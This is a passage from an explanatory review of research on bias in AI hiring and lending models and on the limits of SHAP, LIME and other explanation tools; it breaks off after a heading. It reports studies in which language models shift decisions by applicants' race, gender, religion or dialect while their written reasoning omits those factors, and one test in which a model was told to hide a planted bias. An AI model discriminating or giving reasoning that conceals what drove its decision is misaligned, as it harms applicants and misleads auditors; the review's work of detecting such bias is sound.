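Karvonen and Marks conclude that realistic context induces bias, but the context may partly reveal a sensitivity the models already had. The open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in the simple tests and 40% to 83% in the realistic ones. If a name slightly alters a model's assessment, the decision changes only for candidates near the cutoff, and few candidates are near it when almost all are accepted. In either case, an employer that relied on the simple tests would have wrongly cleared these models of bias.

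The researchers also tested résumés without names. They added a line describing the candidate as an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same cities and have mostly White students. The open models favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges, so deleting names would not have prevented the bias.

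Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college signals prestige and other things besides race. Their best evidence that race was involved is that editing race-related patterns in the models' activations reduced the gap.

### Why other studies found bias in the opposite direction

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* that three embedding models mostly favoured White and male names. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar the texts are. The researchers ranked résumés by their similarity to each of 571 job descriptions in nine occupations and selected the top 10% for each job. They then ran 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation, to see whether Black and White names were equally common among the selected résumés.

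White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests. Male names did better than female ones in 51.9%, and White men's names did better than Black men's names in all 27. These are percentages of tests rather than applicants, so they can't be compared with Karvonen and Marks's gaps in interview rates.

The racial result also depended on which names Wilson and Caliskan chose. In the main tests, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, which is roughly the ratio of White to Black people in the American population. When they used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%.

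A model may therefore respond to how often it has seen a name, as well as to the race and gender the name suggests. Results from the first set of names are probably closer to what real applicants would experience, since White Americans are more numerous. The second set is better for isolating the effect of race.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tests of hiring tools and found that 75% of the results came without any estimate of variability. In the paper's example, two tools both have an average selection ratio of 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the more variable one falls below the 0.8 threshold much more often.

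In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) varied the writer's dialect instead. They gave 12 language models tweets in African American English or standardised American English, without mentioning the writer's race. In the stricter version of the test, the two tweets in each pair had the same meaning. For example, one began "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other began "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated the writer with particular adjectives, jobs and verdicts.

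The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction for 68.7% of texts in African American English and 62.1% of the others. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of texts in African American English and 22.8% of the others. Further tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text suggested that a general penalty for non-standard writing could not explain the stereotypes.

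When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. Developers had trained both models on people's ratings of their answers. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model without this training. GPT-3.5 described African Americans more favourably when asked about them directly, but its associations with the dialect were not measurably different. The researchers suggest that developers filter out open racism but do not train models to treat dialects equally.

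That could help reconcile these results with Karvonen and Marks's, because a model might have learned not to disadvantage Black-sounding names without learning the same about dialect. Nobody can confirm this from the two studies because they tested different models. The newest model in the dialect study was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The dialect study's trials are also much further from realistic use than résumé screening is.

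The results may also depend on the task. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes a paired test in which 19 models labelled short biographies instead of choosing whom to interview. Only the names changed. As the title indicates, the models reproduced racial stereotypes, so a model that favours a group in hiring decisions may still describe its members in stereotyped ways.

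### Tests on models released up to 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models released between 2023 and April 2026, using real advertisements for entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. The table shows the oldest model, two from the years in between, and all four from 2026.

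| Model | Released | Pairs where only the White name got a callback | Pairs where only the Black name did | Gap in favour of White names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.0 points |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.0 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.1 points |
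| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 193 | 354 | −0.7 points |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.6 points |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Its gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment had found among human recruiters at 108 American companies. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, and four, including GPT-oss-120b and GPT-5.4-mini, had no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

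Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The claim that older models favoured White names rests on a single model, but the pattern among later models is much better supported because it appears in models from eight developers. They think the reversal came from changes in how developers train models to behave, but they didn't test this.

A model can respond to names even when its gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different decisions in 11.7% of pairs (2,803), compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but GPT-oss-120b's differing decisions favoured each racial group almost equally often. Race may have affected many of those decisions in opposite directions, or the model may react to any change of name. Pairs with two different White names would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment had none.

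GPT-oss-120b also called back 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same. Gao and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is much larger than any gap they measured.

Another useful control is a résumé with no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one version of Gemini rated a weak résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with none. Other models rated some résumés higher when they had a name. A test that compares only Black and White names would miss an effect common to both, and it can't show whether a gap comes from a penalty for one group or a bonus for the other.

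### Reasons that leave out race and gender

Gao and colleagues allowed the models only one-word answers. Models that write a chain of thought before deciding give an auditor more to examine, but the text is useful only if it includes what influenced the decision. Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful when it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues drew attention to this problem in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and researchers have since looked for it in decisions about job applicants and borrowers.

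Karvonen and Marks examined the commercial models' reasoning in tests where the models had a significant racial or gender gap. They searched the text for keywords and had GPT-4o read it. Neither method found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet with a longer form of reasoning it learned in training. The model favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points and reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's name and pronouns. None of its reasoning on those résumés acknowledged race or gender.

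In one pair, Claude evaluated the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It listed about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree and military work. Claude recommended interviewing Williams and described her skills from government work as transferable. It recommended rejecting Baker, citing a mostly governmental and military background and an outdated résumé format. The two candidates differ in both race and gender, so this pair can't separate the effects of the two. Each explanation is plausible by itself, and Baker's would give him no reason to suspect that an identical résumé had succeeded.

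The reasoning may still have influenced the decision. A name could lead a model to focus on a candidate's weaknesses, and that focus could then lead it to reject the candidate. In that case, the chain of thought would accurately give the weaknesses as a reason for the rejection but omit the name's influence.

### A program that searches for unstated factors

Looking for mentions of race works only if researchers already suspect race. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that proposes the suspects itself. It looks for unverbalized biases, meaning factors that shift a model's decisions without appearing as reasons in its chain of thought. The program works in six steps:

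1. It sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and shows three from each group to a language model, which proposes factors that might sway a biased person. This model sees the applications but not the decisions. For each factor, it describes one edit that would strengthen the factor and one that would weaken it.
2. Another model judges whether the edits change anything else and discards the factors that fail. For hiring, this check and the removal of duplicates reduced 260 proposals to 90.
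3. The model under test decides on the original applications and gives its reasoning. The program drops any factor that the reasoning cites as a justification in more than 30% of responses, because the model is already open about it.
4. For each remaining factor, the model decides on both edited versions of 200 applications. The program applies McNemar's test and repeats it on larger samples, up to 2,500 pairs.
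5. The program corrects for the number of tests. Testing 90 factors at the usual 5% level would produce four or five false alarms on average even if none of them mattered. The program therefore divides 5% by the number of factors, which for 90 gives a threshold of about 0.06%. It requires even stronger evidence to stop a test early, and gives up on factors that have almost no chance of passing.
6. It checks the reasoning in flipped pairs, where the two versions got different decisions. It reports a factor as an unverbalized bias only if no more than 30% of those responses cite it.

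Arcuschin and colleagues ran the program on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The hiring task used real résumés, while the loan and university applications were synthetic.

| Task | Models with an unverbalized bias towards women | Models with an unverbalized bias towards racial or ethnic minorities | Other unverbalized biases |
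|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 (2.8 to 5.1 points) | 5 (2.7 to 5.1 points) | Spanish ability: 1 model (4.0 points) |
| Loans | 5 (1.5 to 2.8 points) | 2 (2.0 to 6.0 points) | Good English: 3 models (2.1 to 4.8 points); formal tone: 2 models (3.3 and 4.4 points); minority religion: 1 model (3.7 points) |
| University admission | 3 (2.6 to 6.0 points) | 4 (2.6 to 5.8 points) | None |

No unverbalized bias favoured men or the racial majority. Karvonen and Marks found the same direction of bias, but with larger hiring gaps. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected. They have no direct evidence for this, and say a proper test would compare the same model before and after such training.

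For 17 of the 52 biases, the 95% confidence interval for the gap includes zero, which seems to contradict the strict significance test. The intervals are probably too wide because the method used to calculate them treats the paired decisions as unrelated.

The researchers checked the program by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants. When they also told the model to hide this, the program detected 34 of 40 biases. When they told the model to be open about it, the program correctly left all 40 off its list of unverbalized biases. The program is less consistent at finding biases that models have without such instructions. In five runs on loan decisions by the smaller Gemma model, it always found a gender bias but found one for minority ethnicity only twice. A factor's absence from the results is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect.

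Many of the factors that influenced the models' decisions appeared in their reasoning. In one hiring test, candidates who lived near the job had a 20-point advantage, and the reasoning mentioned location in every case where the decision flipped. In loan tests of QwQ-32B and a related model without its training in reasoning, about 97% of the factors with significant effects appeared too often in the models' reasoning to count as unverbalized. An auditor can therefore learn a lot about which qualifications matter to a model by reading its chain of thought. But the chain of thought is a poor source for the factors that a company would least want to find, because the remaining 3% or so included race and gender.

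### How often the reasoning mentioned religion and ethnicity

In one loan test, the program added a sentence about the applicant's religion and left the finances unchanged. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than members of the majority religion. In one pair where the decision flipped, the model reasoned that the applicant's debts were too high in one version and that creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped, below the 30% threshold.

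Religion may not have caused every flip. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the models with some randomness, so the same application could get different decisions on different runs. McNemar's test allows for this, because random flips should be equally common in both directions. But the 12.4% figure includes any random flips.

The published gap and significance level imply that about 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If chance caused about 130 flips in each direction, religion caused only about 90. Claude cited religion in its reasoning in about 43 of the flipped pairs (12.4% of 350). If all 43 were among those 90, Claude would have cited religion in almost half of the flips that religion caused. The published figures allow this, but it is unlikely.

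The evidence on ethnicity is much stronger. Over 1,490 pairs, Claude approved minority applicants for loans 6.0 percentage points more often, and it cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision flipped. The same calculation gives about 150 flips, and ethnicity would have caused about 90 of them. Claude cited ethnicity in only two or three of the 150, so it can have done so in at most about 3% of the cases where ethnicity mattered.

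In one pair, the decision flipped for a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564 who wanted to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. Claude rejected the application that described him as Caucasian and wrote in its reasoning that the income was implausible for a janitor, raising the possibility of fraud. It approved the version that described him as African American, citing the same figure as a strong income.

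Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in any of Claude's flipped cases, including those that race or gender caused, so random flips do not affect their finding.

### Imperfect edits and the meaning of bias

Some of the program's edits change more than the factor they are meant to isolate. In one example that tests formal tone, the casual applicant wants money for "a nice vacation", while the formal applicant wants a much-needed vacation that will let the family recharge and create lasting memories. Gemma 3 27B approved only the formal version, but it also gives a more sympathetic reason for the loan. The edits for gender and ethnicity are usually cleaner, since most change only a name, a pronoun or a single descriptive word.

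The Spanish edit adds a qualification, and sometimes translation work, to the résumé. In the paper's example, QwQ-32B cited bilingualism when it approved the candidate, so that decision was not a case of hidden bias. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to separate language skills from ethnicity by testing French, German and Mandarin on four other models. Spanish had the largest effect in three of the four, and French and German had little effect, which suggests that ethnicity contributes to the effect. But each test used only 200 pairs, and none of the results was statistically significant after correction.

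The 30% rule also depends on what counts as citing a factor. Under the paper's definition, a model that dismisses a factor as irrelevant has still cited it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentions applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it sometimes described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a factor changed the decision anyway, the program could leave it off the list of unverbalized biases, even though the stated reasoning would mislead readers. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their filter handles these cases badly. Grok's short list of unverbalized biases is therefore not evidence that it is fairer than the other models.

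Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, and leave it to whoever uses the program to judge whether the shift is unfair. That is hard to judge for good English, which is relevant to many jobs but much less obviously connected to repaying a loan. In one example, Gemma 3 12B approved a small loan to Li Wei, a dental hygienist, when the application was in flawless English, and rejected it when it had grammatical errors. The income, debts and credit score were the same. A lender that used this model could disadvantage immigrants who write imperfect English, and a test that changed only names would probably miss it. In the university task, the same model favoured applicants with minority-sounding names.

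## Explanation tools tested on models whose behaviour is known

A language model's stated reasons can leave out race and gender, and most lending models give no reasons. Auditors therefore often turn to post hoc explanations, which a separate method calculates for a finished model. These explanations can be wrong too. The best check is to explain a model that researchers already understand, either because it is very simple or because they planted a bias in it, and see whether the explanation matches what they know.

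### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME explains one decision by fitting a simple model around it. It makes thousands of altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the original model's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs, g, to those outputs by minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z, where f is the original model and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original input. The weights in g are the explanation. For the lender's Model 2, LIME would give postcode a weight of about 40 points and group membership a weight of about zero, which is correct.

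Ribeiro and his co-authors tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that relied on at most ten features per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of these features on average. They also used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%.

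LIME can attribute a prediction only to parts of the input that it can remove. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No single patch causes that label, so greying out patches cannot explain it.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the output for this applicant and the average output. Imagine revealing the applicant's details one at a time. Each detail gets credit for the change in the expected output when it is revealed. Since the change can depend on what one already knows, SHAP averages the credit over every possible order. The credit for input i is its Shapley value:

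φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum covers every subset S that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half.

Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of adding up credit has three properties at once. The credits and the average output must add up to the model's actual output. A missing input must get no credit. If a model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's credit must not fall. The proof takes v(S) as given, but there is more than one reasonable way to calculate it.

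A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in 2017, and the European Court of Justice suggested something similar in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A rejected applicant to Model 2 might learn that living in postcode 1 would have raised their chance of approval from 28% to 68%. One query to the model can confirm this. But applicants from both groups get the same explanation, and it doesn't show that 70% of group B live in the disadvantaged postcode, compared with 20% of group A. In a model with many inputs, many changes could reverse a decision, and the applicant usually hears about only a few.

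### SHAP applied to Model 2

Suppose the application form records both group and postcode, but Model 2 does not use group. An applicant from group A in postcode 1 has a 68% chance of approval. The average over all applicants is 50%, so SHAP divides the difference of 18 percentage points among the applicant's features.

The simpler version, marginal SHAP, fills in unknown inputs at random from the whole population, which breaks any correlation between them and the known inputs. If only the applicant's membership of group A is known, the postcode is drawn from the whole population and the expected output stays at 50%. If only the postcode is known, the expected output is 68%. Group therefore gets no credit in either order, and postcode gets all 18 points.

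Conditional SHAP keeps the correlations between inputs by filling in unknown inputs with values from people who share the known ones. Since 80% of group A live in postcode 1, learning that the applicant belongs to A raises the expected output from 50% to 60%, and learning the postcode then raises it to 68%. Group therefore gets 10 points and postcode 8, but postcode gets all 18 if it is learned first. Averaging the two orders gives group 5 points and postcode 13, although the model never uses group.

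| Applicant | Chance of approval | Marginal SHAP: group, postcode | Conditional SHAP: group, postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, postcode 1 | 68% | 0, +18 | +5, +13 |
| Group A, postcode 2 | 28% | 0, −22 | +5, −27 |
| Group B, postcode 1 | 68% | 0, +18 | −5, +23 |
| Group B, postcode 2 | 28% | 0, −22 | −5, −17 |
| Average for group A | 60% | 0, +10 | +5, +5 |
| Average for group B | 40% | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

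Marginal SHAP credits postcode with an average of +10 points for applicants in group A and −10 for those in group B, a difference equal to the 20-point gap between the groups. Each applicant's credits add up to their own output minus the overall average, so an auditor who knows everyone's group can divide any gap between the groups' average outputs among the model's inputs.

Such a calculation can expose proxies that simpler checks miss, as in the variant of Model 2 that combines phone contracts with the hour of application. Marginal SHAP gives each input 9 points for an applicant with a favoured combination and −11 for anyone else. Each input averages +5 points in group A and −5 in group B. Together the two inputs account for the whole gap, so the auditor knows to examine them.

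### What the two versions of SHAP measure

Marginal SHAP is suited to finding out how a model responds to the entries on a form. Conditional SHAP is suited to finding out how much a fact about a person helps predict the model's output, whether or not the model uses that fact. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither is right in general. They trained a model to predict defaults on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's details by the credit they received under each version. They then replaced the top-ranked details with average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they followed the marginal SHAP ranking, because conditional SHAP spreads credit to details that the model barely uses. But conditional SHAP was better at finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined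 a simulated drug response.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think conditional SHAP is a mistake. In their main example, which is starker than Model 2, a function returns its first input and ignores the second, but the two inputs always have the same value. Conditional SHAP divides the credit equally between them. The researchers distinguish a fact about a person from the entry that represents it in the computer. Only the entry affects the output, so one can calculate marginal SHAP without knowing how the facts cause each other. In the terms used for the lender, marginal SHAP describes the internal pathway and leaves out the upstream one.

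A report that refers only to "SHAP" may be ambiguous. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then suggested treating the inputs as independent to simplify the calculation, which gives marginal SHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by calculating its fairness test, the Equal Treatment Inspector, with both conditional and marginal SHAP on four prediction tasks from US census data.

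Conditional SHAP can help find proxies because it can give credit to an input that a model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body-mass index, and conditional SHAP still gave body-mass index some credit because it was correlated with the inputs the model did use. They suggest that auditors could detect reliance on an excluded sensitive attribute in the same way, although they admit that an ordinary correlation analysis can also identify proxies. For the lender, the 5 points for group are a sign that postcode carries information about group, but not that anything is improper, because conditional SHAP would give group exactly the same credit in Model 3, which uses income. Credit for group also does not show that a model uses it, since conditional SHAP attributes 10 points of the gap to group in Model 2, which does not use group, and about 17.5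 points in Model 1, which does.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes another version, which counts both the direct and the indirect contributions of each input. It calculates what would happen if someone set an input, including any effect on the other inputs. For Model 2, it gives the same result as conditional SHAP if group membership influences where people live, and the same result as marginal SHAP if the two only share a common cause. The auditor has to know beforehand which of these is true, because the calculation cannot determine it.

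Marginal SHAP has a different weakness because it relies on the model's output for people who do not exist. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as an out-of-distribution problem. For the lender's model that adds 70 points for postcode 1 and subtracts 30 for the matching area code, marginal SHAP credits an applicant from postcode 1 with +31.5 points for the postcode and −13.5 for the area code. It calculates these numbers using imaginary applicants who have the area code but live in postcode 2, to whom the model would give a −2% chance of approval. Conditional SHAP avoids these applicants and gives each input 9 points, but it cannot distinguish this model from one that ignores the area code.

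The choice of version also matters for proposals to use SHAP to test for discrimination. A model satisfies demographic parity if its scores do not depend on the protected attribute. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020) treats a model as meeting this standard if SHAP gives that attribute almost no credit. Under marginal SHAP, Model 2 would pass this test with a perfect score despite its 20-point gap.

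Jain and colleagues also applied their test to COMPAS. They did not have its formula, so they used ProPublica's data to train a model to imitate it. Race received an average absolute credit of 0.05 in the imitation, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race at random. The imitation therefore used race, but COMPAS itself may not, because the imitation could have used race to make up for questionnaire answers it did not have.

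### The impossibility theorem

People often read more into an attribution than a division of credit. A rejected applicant may assume that an input with positive credit is worth increasing, and an auditor may assume that an input with zero credit does not matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither conclusion follows in general, for any attribution method with two properties that SHAP has:

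- **Completeness:** the credits add up to the model's output for this person minus its average output over a comparison population, called the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model.

A model with one input shows why these properties cause trouble. Suppose a lender uses only income, gives someone earning $40,000 a 50% chance of approval, and approves 40% of applicants on average. By completeness, income must get 10 points of credit, whether earning slightly more would raise this applicant's chance, lower it or make no difference. If the lender then approves more people who earn over $100,000 and the average rises to 50%, this applicant's income gets no credit, although nothing has changed for anyone earning around $40,000. Linearity extends the argument to models with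 many inputs, because if a model ignores all but one input, that input must get the same credit as if it were the only one.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the input must vary continuously around the person's value, and the baseline must include some values outside the range of interest. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

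Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any rule based only on the attribution, specificity cannot exceed 1 minus sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the lowest probability with which the rule flags any model that responds to the input, and specificity is the lowest probability with which it clears any model that doesn't. If an auditor's rule flags every responsive model at least 90% of the time, it clears some unresponsive models at most 10% of the time. The auditor could do as well by ignoring the attribution and flagging 90% of models at random.

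The theorem limits what anyone can infer from an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is therefore not quite right to summarise the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the models that cause trouble are rare in practice. In a family of very simple curves, with one coefficient drawn at random from a normal distribution, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also ran experiments on five standard tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three standard image datasets.

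For each dataset, the researchers trained ten neural networks and picked 20 examples. They moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range to see how the network behaved. Then they checked whether attributions could predict whether raising or lowering the input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment, as was integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference input. LIME and the model's slope at the example were sometimes much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

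### Direct queries and what the theorem leaves standing

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then querying the model many times. An auditor can test whether a model responds to an input by varying that input at random and checking whether the output changes. This test never reports a response in a model that has none. The chance that n queries detect a responsive model is at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, where δ is the size of the range searched, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. Five queries give at least a 92% chance of detection when the smallest change that matters is 1%, the range is 5% and the maximum slope is 1.

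The number of queries needed rises steeply when several inputs act together. The researchers calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 queries for ten inputs and about 20 billion for 25. These figures are worst-case guarantees, and a real model may need far fewer queries. But a bias that depends on a rare combination of many inputs could go undetected with any practical number of random queries.

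Paired tests need far fewer queries because the auditor already knows which change to test, such as a different name. They are the kind of direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

The theorem doesn't rule out several uses of attribution. For a linear model, every method studied correctly recovers how the output responds to each input. The model's slope is reliable for sufficiently small changes. The proof assumes continuous inputs, and although it could extend to inputs with many separate values, it doesn't cover Model 2, whose inputs have only two values each. Dividing a gap between groups among the inputs is also safe, because completeness guarantees that the inputs' shares add up to the difference in average outputs. That calculation doesn't predict what would happen if someone's income rose a little.

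### Tests with planted cues

In an early test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately planted a flaw in a classifier by training it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf and no husky had snow behind it. LIME highlighted the snow, and 25 of 27 graduate students then mentioned it as a possible basis for the classifier's decisions, up from 12 before they saw the explanations. Snow is easy to see and name, which made this a favourable case for LIME.

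Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made the task harder. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every image of one class. They counted a network as tainted only if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as clean only if this happened at most 10% of the time.

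The researchers then produced heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its credit, and compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The scores measure visual similarity rather than detection rates, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and two random images score close to 0. Each pair of numbers gives the tainted network's score first and the clean network's second, both for images that contain the tag.

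| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network didn't. For dogs, the gradient heatmaps matched the tag better in the clean network than in the tainted one. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have little idea whether the network relied on it.

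None of the methods reliably revealed that a network relied on the blurred background. TCAV, an alternative that measures how much a network relies on a concept the user names in advance, gave fewer false alarms and detected tags and stripes. But it also struggled with blur, and it can't test for a concept nobody has thought of. In an accompanying study of 200 people, no explanation led participants to conclusively reject tainted networks unless the researchers had warned them what to look for.

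Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the tools are ineffective when the cue is unknown, but their evidence is less clear than their evidence of false alarms. They compared heatmaps from tainted and clean networks on images without the cue, expecting high similarity if the tool gave no warning. For the hand X-rays, three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak similarity. The heatmaps therefore differed, but not in a way that pointed to a tag.

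Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, measured how well explanations distinguish tainted networks from clean ones. They planted one of three cues in computer-generated images of simple shapes, using a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 tainted networks and 100 clean ones. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

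| Type of explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Most influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The classifier did better than chance even on images that lacked the cue and came from unrelated classes. For 3D shapes, it was at least 98% accurate on these images, although people could see nothing unusual in the heatmaps it used. Explanations therefore contain more evidence of spurious cues than people can find in them.

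An auditor could not easily use this evidence. The classifier was trained on 70 networks tainted with the exact cue it was meant to detect, so the cue was "unknown" only in that it might be absent from the image. Someone auditing a single lending model has no set of otherwise identical models with a known bias for comparison.

The results also suggest that explanation tools are worst at finding cues spread over large parts of an image, the kind that matters most in medical images. In most of these tests, blur and noise were harder to detect from heatmaps than a tag or stripe. Information about race is spread over chest X-rays in a similar way.

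### Attribution tests on language models

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied social bias in language models that detect hate speech. They chose comments that mentioned a race, gender or religion and swapped the group for another, as in a paired test. They measured how biased each prediction was by how much the model's output changed. They then applied 16 variants of attribution methods to see whether the methods gave more credit to the words that identified a group when the prediction was biased.

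The best methods did this well, and most of their correlations with the measured bias were statistically significant. For BERT, an older kind of language model, occlusion worked best. It deletes a word and records how much the output changes. For Qwen3-4B, a newer model that can follow instructions, the best methods used the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the output responds to small changes in the input. Methods that also estimated whether each word pushed the output up or down did considerably worse. The bias-detection results held for models trained to reduce bias, and attributions identified biased predictions better than language models' own judgments did.

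This is the most encouraging evidence for attribution as a way to find bias, but the task was favourable. The researchers knew which words identified a group, so they could run the paired test directly and did not need attribution to predict its result. Occlusion is itself almost a paired test. The study does not show that attribution could find a bias based on dialect or an applicant's college if nobody had listed the relevant words.

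The same attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models, so an employer deciding which screening model to buy would still need to compare outcomes. Wang and colleagues also left out models that reason before answering, because attributions for those models fell mainly on the written reasoning rather than the original text. This seriously limits the use of attributions to audit such models in hiring and lending.

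Part of what looks like bias in an attribution can come from the attribution method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines the preferences that these methods have for certain words and positions in a text. It points out that if the model were the only source of these preferences, every method would show the same ones for the same model. The preferences differ between methods, so at least some methods must add their own. Nobody knows which methods are the most biased, because there is no neutral explanation to compare them with.

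Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution depends on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist would help an auditor reproduce an attribution, but not determine which of two conflicting attributions is relevant to a discrimination complaint.

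The owner of a discriminatory model can also make its explanations look innocent, as Wang and colleagues note.

### The defence of post hoc explanations in medicine

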